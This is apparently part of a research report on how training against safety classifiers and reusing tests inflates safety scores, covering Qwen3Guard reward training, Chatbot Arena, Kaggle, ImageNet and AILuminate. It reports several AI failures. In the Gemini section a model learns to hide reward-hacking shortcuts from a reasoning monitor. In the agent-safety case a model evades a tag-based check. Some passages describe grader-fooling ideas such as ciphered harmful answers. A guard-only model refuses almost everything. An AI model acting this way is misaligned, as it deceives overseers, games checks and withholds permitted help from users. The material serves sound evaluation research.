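Because blocked answers count as harmless, these scores measure only the harm in answers that Llama Guard 2 accepted. For the 7B model, training with the threshold term alone cut that harm from 0.19 to 0.03. As rated by GPT-4.1, the classifier's misses became rarer or milder, whereas exploitation would have made them more common or more severe. The model's helpfulness on ordinary requests rose slightly, so it did not reduce harm by refusing them.

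With the threshold term alone, the smallest model came to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24, on a scale where 1 is an outright refusal and 4 is a full answer. Adding the helpfulness score prevented this but also removed most of the safety gain.

The prompt-aware reward depended on whether a separate check classed the prompt as safe or unsafe. For prompts classed as unsafe, training rewarded answers that scored as more unsafe, to make them easier for the filter to catch, and for the rest it rewarded safer answers. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all four. The filter still missed some unsafe answers, and raising the unsafe share of draws makes a system more dangerous unless the miss rate falls at least in proportion.

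Weaker classifiers gave a worse tradeoff between harmlessness and helpfulness. With the threshold term alone and Google's ShieldGemma 2B as the filter, the 7B model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10. With a much smaller IBM classifier, harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71. After training, both systems were still more harmful than the one trained with Llama Guard 2.

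These results don't establish that ordinary training pushes answers towards the threshold. Ball and Haupt compared their models only with untuned ones, and none of their experiments included a model trained simply to pass. Their theorem shows that scores near the threshold are bad for the system, but it doesn't show that training produces such scores. Whether it does probably depends on the reward. A plain accept-or-reject reward gives the model no reason to score further below the threshold than it needs to allow for random variation, while a reward based on the score itself keeps favouring lower scores, all the way to zero.

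The theorem also assumes that answers with higher scores are more likely to be unsafe. A classifier that gives a dangerous answer in cipher a score of 0.02 violates this assumption, and the threshold term would give that answer a reward of 0.48, nearly the maximum. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could produce more answers on which the classifier is confidently wrong. They used GPT-4.1 as a strong outside judge partly to detect such cases, though it could make some of the same mistakes. They ran each setting once, limited training answers to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), and left open what happens if the deployed system uses a different classifier than training did.

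### A guard model as the reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model against a fixed classifier, though for a different purpose. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter assistant, with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard as the reward. In the guard-only version, an answer earned 1 if the guard labelled both the answer and the model's written reasoning "safe", and 0 otherwise. The middle label, "controversial", counted as a failure.

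A second version, the hybrid reward, was meant to keep the assistant from refusing everything. The basic reward was another model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe text and at −5 for a refusal. A refusal therefore usually got a higher reward than a harmful answer and a lower reward than a useful, harmless one.

To avoid grading the assistant with the same classifier that rewarded it, the team had two other models judge the results. One was the much larger Qwen3-235B, and the other was WildGuard, a guard model from outside Alibaba. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The team trained and tested the assistant both with and without written reasoning before its answers.

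| Reward used in training | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reasoning) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard only (no reasoning) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid (no reasoning) | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| None (with reasoning) | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Guard only (with reasoning) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid (with reasoning) | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

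The judges agreed almost perfectly about the guard-only model because it refused nearly every request. Its safety score was accurate, but the model was close to useless on this test set. If its answers had scored near the guard's threshold, as Ball and Haupt's argument suggests, the outside judges would probably have disagreed about many of them. Refusing seems to have been the easiest way to pass the guard. The training prompts were all harmful, so the assistant had no examples from which to learn when refusing was wrong. Ball and Haupt's training mix included ordinary instructions, which may be one reason their larger models kept answering.

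Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Without written reasoning, the guard-only model scored 19.5% on a mathematics competition, compared with 19.1% before training, and 42.0% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 41.7%. Its win rate on open-ended requests fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. A team that checked these results and the safety score, but not refusals, could have concluded that the training had worked without side effects.

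The two judges' results differed much more for the hybrid model. When the trained model answered without written reasoning, WildGuard classified 1.9% of its answers as unsafe and Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe, seven times as many. Training reduced unsafe answers by 95% according to WildGuard and by 74% according to Qwen3-235B.

If Qwen3-235B's verdicts are treated as the truth, the same figures give a lower bound on WildGuard's miss rate, the share of unsafe answers it accepts. Before training, WildGuard accepted 64.7% of answers but only 47.5% were safe, so at least 17.2% of all answers were misses, or at least 33% of the unsafe ones. After hybrid training, at least 11.6% of all answers were misses, or at least 86% of the unsafe ones.

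Selection alone could explain such a high miss rate, even if the assistant had not learned to fool guard models. Training removes the unsafe answers that guard models recognise, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss. Large-scale exploitation of the guard models should have raised the total number of misses, but it fell from at least 17.2 in 100 to at most 13.5. A shift towards subtler harms could still be hidden in these totals, and finding it would require reading the answers.

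These figures also allow a comparison between discarding unsafe answers and training against them. If someone had filtered the untrained assistant's answers through WildGuard, at least 27% of the accepted ones would have been unsafe by Qwen3-235B's standard. The hybrid model's answers were 13.5% unsafe with no filter. The comparison is rough, because the reward came from Qwen3Guard, not WildGuard. But the pessimistic prediction that training on a test leaves the true rate unchanged clearly failed here. Learning that carried over from one prompt to another probably explains the difference.

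The reason the judges disagreed so much is less clear. The hybrid model wrote many partial answers to harmful requests, which are harder to judge than refusals, and this may have contributed. Qwen3-235B was also the stricter judge before any training. Another possible cause is the "controversial" label. The guard-only reward explicitly counted it as a failure, but the formula for the hybrid reward penalises only text labelled "unsafe". If controversial answers were not penalised, training did not discourage them. People did not label the results, so the true unsafe share could be closer to either judge's figure or outside the range between them.

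The choice of training prompts limited what the assistant could learn about the guard's errors. The team first drew eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the guard judged all eight safe or all eight unsafe, because the assistant learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. This removes any prompt on which the guard misses every unsafe answer, so training neither punishes nor rewards those answers. It also removes many of the hardest prompts, where the assistant most needs training. With the error rates in the earlier example, the classifier would reject all eight answers to the hard prompt 46% of the time.

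A much simpler check produced a clear case of evasion. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aimed to stop a model from using software tools when a request was malicious. The training penalised any output that contained the tag marking a tool call, but the model could leave out the tag and still try to call the tools. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to recognise refusals and added its verdict to the reward. A rule that looks for one piece of text is far easier to evade than a guard model that reads the whole answer, so this case is evidence of the mechanism but not of how often it affects safety classifiers. The new classifier is also fixed and needs its own outside check.

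### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported the clearest recent case of training that improved a measured signal while worsening the behaviour it was meant to track. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

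Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

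The 61% figure measures how often certain words appeared, so it exaggerates how much the model concealed. The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, compared with 88.8% at the start. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more. Anyone who read the reasoning would still have caught most of the cheating, but would have missed about four times as many cases as before.

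In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, the frequency of words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although other differences between the two runs could also explain it. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The result transfers only partly to classifiers that read final answers. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the same shortcut, so it loses almost nothing by hiding the shortcut. A safety classifier reads the harmful text itself, so the model has to change its answer to get a dangerous one through. Many changes that would fool the classifier, such as removing the key instructions, would also make the answer less dangerous. Other changes would not, such as putting the answer in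 a cipher that the user can read, or leaving out the warning about paracetamol while keeping a reassuring tone. Google's figures therefore show that this kind of failure is real, but they can't be used to estimate how much training would raise a safety classifier's miss rate.

They do apply directly to one feature of the Qwen team's reward, which required the guard to approve the reasoning as well as the answer. This deliberately puts pressure on the reasoning, similar to what Google did by accident. The outside judges' safety scores would not show whether the assistant had stopped making unsafe plans or only stopped writing them down. In Google's comparison run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when the grading excluded its reasoning, which suggests that a developer who rewards only the final answer can keep the reasoning as a separate source of evidence.

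## Records of repeated evaluation in competitions and AI development

Competitions and public benchmarks show what happens when many people reuse one test in ordinary work. The longest records come from data-science contests and image recognition, where scoring uses known correct answers instead of a classifier's verdicts. These records can therefore reveal a sampling gap but not a classifier gap.

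### Kaggle competitions

Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing scores on reused and unused test data on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, "frequently reveals significant overfitting". Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked this in 2019 in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found much less overfitting than expected.

Kaggle splits a competition's test data into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants submit predictions for all of it without knowing which items belong to which part. They see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner at the end. The public score minus the private score therefore estimates the sampling gap, with some chance variation.

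The study covered 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 34 of them, the score was plain accuracy. For most of these, the average gap over all submissions was within 2 percentage points of zero, with gaps spread evenly in both directions. The five contests with larger gaps all had unusual data. One had not split its data properly at random, one had about 4,000 test items that came from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. The other 86 contests used different scoring rules and looked broadly similar.

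If adaptation inflates scores, it should inflate the best public scores most, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the largest overstatement was about 1 point. A more sensitive test compared each gap between public and private scores with what a random split would produce. In most of these contests, it found more large gaps than chance would explain. The signs were strongest among the top submissions and weakest among each team's first, which is the pattern adaptation would produce. But some of these test sets had around 200,000 items, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically detectable.

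Large test sets don't fully explain the good result. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. If one entrant had used that many submissions for the voting attack described earlier, on evenly split yes-or-no labels, it would have inflated their public score by about 12 points. Entrants trying to build good models evidently did nothing like this.

The result is less reassuring for a safety team with 500 or 1,000 prompts. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting. A gap of 1 point barely changed the error rate in a contest where accuracy was around 55%, but it would hide a fifth of the failures of a model that fails on 5% of safety prompts.

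Results for automated tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed searches in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. In about 40% of these searches, the paper found "overtuning", where continued search leads to a choice that does worse on new data than an earlier one.

### New images for old benchmarks

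*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* notes that researchers have reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images to see whether those results held up. They also built a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

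All the models did worse on the new images. More than 60 models dropped 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, and more than 30 dropped 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Chance could account for only about 1 point of the ImageNet drop.

Recht and colleagues nevertheless think adaptation is an unlikely cause. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the old images, so adaptation should have made their scores drop further. Instead, the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

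| Benchmark and model | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

When accuracy is near 100%, this argument depends on the scale used to measure the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's error rate less than doubled. Converting the accuracies to positions on a normal curve shows that both models fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. These similar drops still give no sign of extra overfitting in the newer model, but they are weaker evidence against it than the slope of 1.7 suggests.

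The more likely explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how many paid workers had agreed that an image showed its label. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on one version, 3 points lower on another and 2 points higher on the third. All three contained correctly labelled images from the same website. The version with the 12-point drop matched the original most closely in worker agreement, so the researchers could not say exactly what made its images harder. They also could not rule out a form of adaptation that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

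A safety team that writes new prompts to check for a sampling gap faces the same ambiguity. If its assistant's pass rate drops from 98% to 94%, the team may have overfitted the old prompts or written harder new ones. Running the pre-tuning version on both sets helps to show which happened. If its pass rate also drops on the new prompts, they are probably harder, and if only the tuned version's rate drops, the tuning is the likelier cause. The cleaner solution, which Kaggle uses, is to write one large pool of prompts at the start, split it at random and hold part of it back.

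Reusing a test set can make scores wrong without changing how models rank. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) observes that researchers commonly tune models on the test set, and suggests they do so because they assume that comparisons between models tuned this way are fair. It also notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect when every model is tuned on the test set. Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't support a developer's claim that an assistant is safe 98% of the time, because that claim depends on the score, not the ranking.

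### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by user votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each language model. On the usual rating scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many unnamed versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained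 to the Arena's organisers about its own treatment.

Two copies of the same Cohere model, submitted under different names to test how much choice could help, scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. The 95% margins were about 20 points either way, so the difference is well within chance. A company that can choose between two such scores benefits from this variation because it will publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

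With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above its true rating on average. Larger gains require versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulated versions differed in true skill, so part of the gain was a real improvement in the qualities voters prefer, and the rest was luck.

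Private testing also benefits a company by giving it the prompts that users send to its models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena users constantly write new prompts, so memorising old ones cannot by itself explain a high Arena rating. But a model can still adapt to the kinds of question they ask and the answers they like, and new prompts don't correct for this, just as they don't correct for a gap in a classifier.

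### Why the records disagree

Kaggle and the Arena differ most in which score is reported after a model is chosen. Kaggle computes the final score on data that nobody has used for tuning, while a company on the Arena could publish the same score it had used to choose the model. New votes after release would gradually dilute the part of that score due to luck, but the launch ranking would already have had its effect.

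The amount of noise also matters. Most Kaggle test sets in the study were large compared with the differences between entries, while the Arena's margins of error were wide enough to cover several competing models. Kaggle also records every submission, so outsiders could later measure the gap. The Arena's private versions became known only because Singh and colleagues sampled its votes for three months.

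Like a Kaggle entrant, a safety team is usually trying to build a better model, not to attack the test. In most other ways it is closer to the companies on the Arena. It often has a small test set, chooses which version and score to publish, and relies on a judge whose preferences a model can learn. The theory of similar models, covered earlier, suggests the sampling gap may still be small.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts and hidden graders

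The industry group MLCommons designed AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots, with repeated testing in mind. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. The benchmark's 24,000 prompts were drawn at random from one pool and divided into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential and holds unused prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set while it watches for signs of overfitting.

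Several language models grade the answers together. Some are guard models with extra training for this benchmark, and others are general models with special instructions. People check a small share of the verdicts. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines them, because a developer could otherwise build the grader into its product and, in the words of Ghosh and colleagues, achieve a perfect score "despite being less than perfectly safe". Regenerating answers until a fixed classifier accepts them creates the same problem.

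AILuminate's rules on repeated testing are stricter for the official test than for the practice test. Ghosh and colleagues list unlimited runs by developers as a possible failure of the benchmark, and the response they adopted is not to allow evaluation on demand. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer receives only a grade report from the official test, with no list of the prompts its system failed. Developers can keep using the practice test until their model is ready, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, but its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid them to publish the results.

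This arrangement protects well against a sampling gap. The practice and official sets come from the same pool, so an untuned system should get similar scores on both, and a much better practice score would suggest overfitting. The arrangement protects less well against a classifier gap. One form of the practice test, which MLCommons runs online, uses the same private grader as the official test and lets developers see how it classified individual answers. A developer who tunes against those classifications can learn which kinds of unsafe answers the grader misses, even without seeing its weights. Exploiting those errors would raise both scores, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

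MLCommons also discourages techniques that raise the score without making a system correspondingly safer, and it may exclude developers who use them. It prohibits developers from advertising a result for a system whose weights, instructions or safety filters differ from those tested. The official prompts often reach the system through the developer's own servers, in which case they stay secret only if nobody there records them for later training.

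Ghosh and colleagues say that grader error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of answers. They tuned the grader to miss few unsafe answers, which makes it wrongly flag safe ones at a high rate. A system can earn the top grade, "Excellent", only if the grader flags at most 0.1% of its answers, or 12 in 12,000. A perfectly safe system would miss that grade if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers.

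The other grades compare a system's share of flagged answers with that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to cancel much of the bias, but it cancels only part. Suppose 0.5% of a system's answers and 2% of the reference system's are unsafe, and the grader flags every unsafe answer but also 2% of safe ones. The measured shares are then 2.5% and 4.0%. The system should earn "Very Good" because its share of unsafe answers is a quarter of the reference's, but the measured ratio is 0.63, so it earns only "Good".

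Even a perfect grader would miss some harm, because it applies the benchmark's own definition of a bad answer. For medical, legal and financial questions, that definition allows any answer with a disclaimer, accurate or not. An answer about cold remedies that leaves out the paracetamol warning but tells the customer to ask a pharmacist would probably pass. The benchmark also doesn't penalise needless refusals. MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark focuses on hazards over usefulness and that its simulated users don't include expert attackers. In a separate pilot that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a tool that adapted its prompts to the model raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

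### Four facts to look for in a system card

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes how they tested it. A safety pass rate in such a document is hard to interpret without four facts:

- Which grader scored the answers. The two judges in the Qwen team's experiment gave unsafe shares for the same model that differed sevenfold.
- Whether the developer also used that grader in training, or to filter training data or answers. If so, the pass rate partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy the grader.
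- Whether the developer replaced the prompts or the grader when scores came close to 100%. A model that passes 99.5% of 1,000 prompts fails on only five, and a team can fix five failures by hand without making the model safer elsewhere. New prompts restore the test's value but break the comparison with older scores, unless the developer also runs an older model on them.
- Whether people rechecked a random sample of the accepted answers, how many they read and how many they judged unsafe. Rechecking only the rejected answers would find false alarms but no misses.

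If a system card doesn't mention a human recheck, readers can't tell whether the developer did one, so they don't know the size of the classifier gap. The grader's name doesn't show whether it is independent of the grader used in training, because a company may train with one version and test with a closely related one that makes many of the same errors.

AILuminate's documents cover most of this in outline. They describe the type of grader the benchmark uses and note that reserve prompts exist and that people check a small share of verdicts. Only the developer knows whether it has tuned its model against the grader.

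### What an independent audit costs

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the answers that users would see. The number they must read depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. If a share p of answers is unsafe, the chance that n independent answers contain no unsafe one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This chance is 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if the readers find no failures in n answers, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share is about 3/n. After 300 clean answers the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are unsafe, the readers must check about 30,000 and find no failures.

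Reading 30,000 answers at one minute each takes 500 hours, or 1,000 if two people read each answer. Medical or legal answers would take longer and need better-paid readers. One failure raises the number of answers needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to 63,000. If readers overlook a fifth of unsafe answers, they need to read 37,500 even if they find no failures.

The audit is also likely to succeed only if the true rate is well below the limit. If exactly 1 in 30,000 answers is unsafe, a third of the limit, a sample of 30,000 will contain no unsafe answers only 37% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Ziegler and colleagues, who aimed at failure rates of this order, had people label about 100,000 sentences.

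These numbers are valid only if the answers are independent and come from the deployed system. Thirty answers to each of 1,000 prompts give much less information about new prompts than one answer to each of 30,000 prompts. If the product regenerates rejected answers, the sample must come from the full process, including regeneration.

When a team reads a sample of answers to look for the classifier's misses, the sample has to include some of the safest-looking answers, which are usually the vast majority. Reading mostly answers scored close to the threshold could save money, and it works if misses cluster there. But it fails for misses that the classifier scores as perfectly safe, which are the ones that selection and training would favour.

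An audit applies to one version of the system. Repeating a 30,000-answer audit after each of forty tuning rounds would take 1.2 million labels, so most teams could run it only at the end. If a team fixes the failures that readers found and then checks the new version on the same prompts, the audit set becomes part of the tuning loop.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

A team that knows its classifier's error rates can estimate the unsafe share from the pass rate. The earlier formula for the chance that a single draw passes was s = um + (1 − u)(1 − g), where u is the unsafe share, m the miss rate and g the false-alarm rate. Solving it for u gives

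u = (1 − g − s) / (1 − g − m)

In the table at the start, the classifier missed 10% of unsafe answers, wrongly rejected 15% of safe ones and passed 77.5% of all answers. The formula gives an unsafe share of 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%, which is correct. The formula works only for first draws, because a loop's final pass rate depends mainly on its retry limit.

Now suppose the team tunes the assistant and the pass rate rises to 84%. The table shows what that could mean.

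| Error rates on the tuned assistant's answers | Unsafe share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (10% misses, 15% false alarms) | 1.3% |
| 60% misses, 15% false alarms | 4.0% |
| 10% misses, 5% false alarms | 12.9% |

With the old error rates, tuning seems to have removed almost 90% of the unsafe answers. If the tuned assistant's remaining unsafe answers are mostly ones the classifier misses, the true share of unsafe answers is three times higher than this estimate. If tuning mainly taught the assistant to phrase safe answers to avoid false alarms, the share of unsafe answers has gone up.

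Iyengar's results and the Qwen team's experiment suggest that such shifts are realistic. Error rates from a public data set, or from the assistant before tuning, can therefore give a badly wrong correction. The team doing the tuning has to measure the rates on the tuned assistant's own outputs, by having people label a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers.

Sometimes an impossible result from the formula shows that the error rates are out of date. A classifier that rejects 15% of safe answers and 90% of unsafe ones can pass at most 85% of any mixture. If the measured pass rate is 90%, the formula gives an unsafe share of −6.7%, so at least one of the error rates must have changed, unless the sample is very small.

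The correction is also imprecise when harm is rare. With 1,000 answers and a pass rate of 84%, the estimate of 1.3% has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from sampling error alone. An error of 1 point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by another 1.3 points. No realistic sample would let a team use this formula to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are unsafe. Reading accepted answers directly is the better method for that. The correction is more useful for tracking a common problem across large amounts of unlabelled traffic, after people have labelled a sample from the same version.

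### What the records leave out

Developers rarely publish how many versions they tested or how many rounds of tuning they did before reporting a safety score. A 98% pass rate from a single run is stronger evidence of safety than the same rate from the best of forty attempts, but readers can't tell which one they are seeing. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish the score of every version submitted. For internal safety tests, even a count of the runs on each prompt set would help readers judge the sampling gap.

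A steady score across releases, or across old and new prompts, also does not show that the classifier gap is small. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 4% of safe answers. In one release, 2% of answers are unsafe and the classifier misses 10% of them. In the next, 4% are unsafe and it misses 53%. The pass rate is 94.3% both times, however many fresh prompts are used, but the share of all answers that are unsafe and accepted rises from 0.2% to 2.1%. If people read 1,000 accepted answers from each release, they would find about 2 unsafe ones in the first and 22 in the second.
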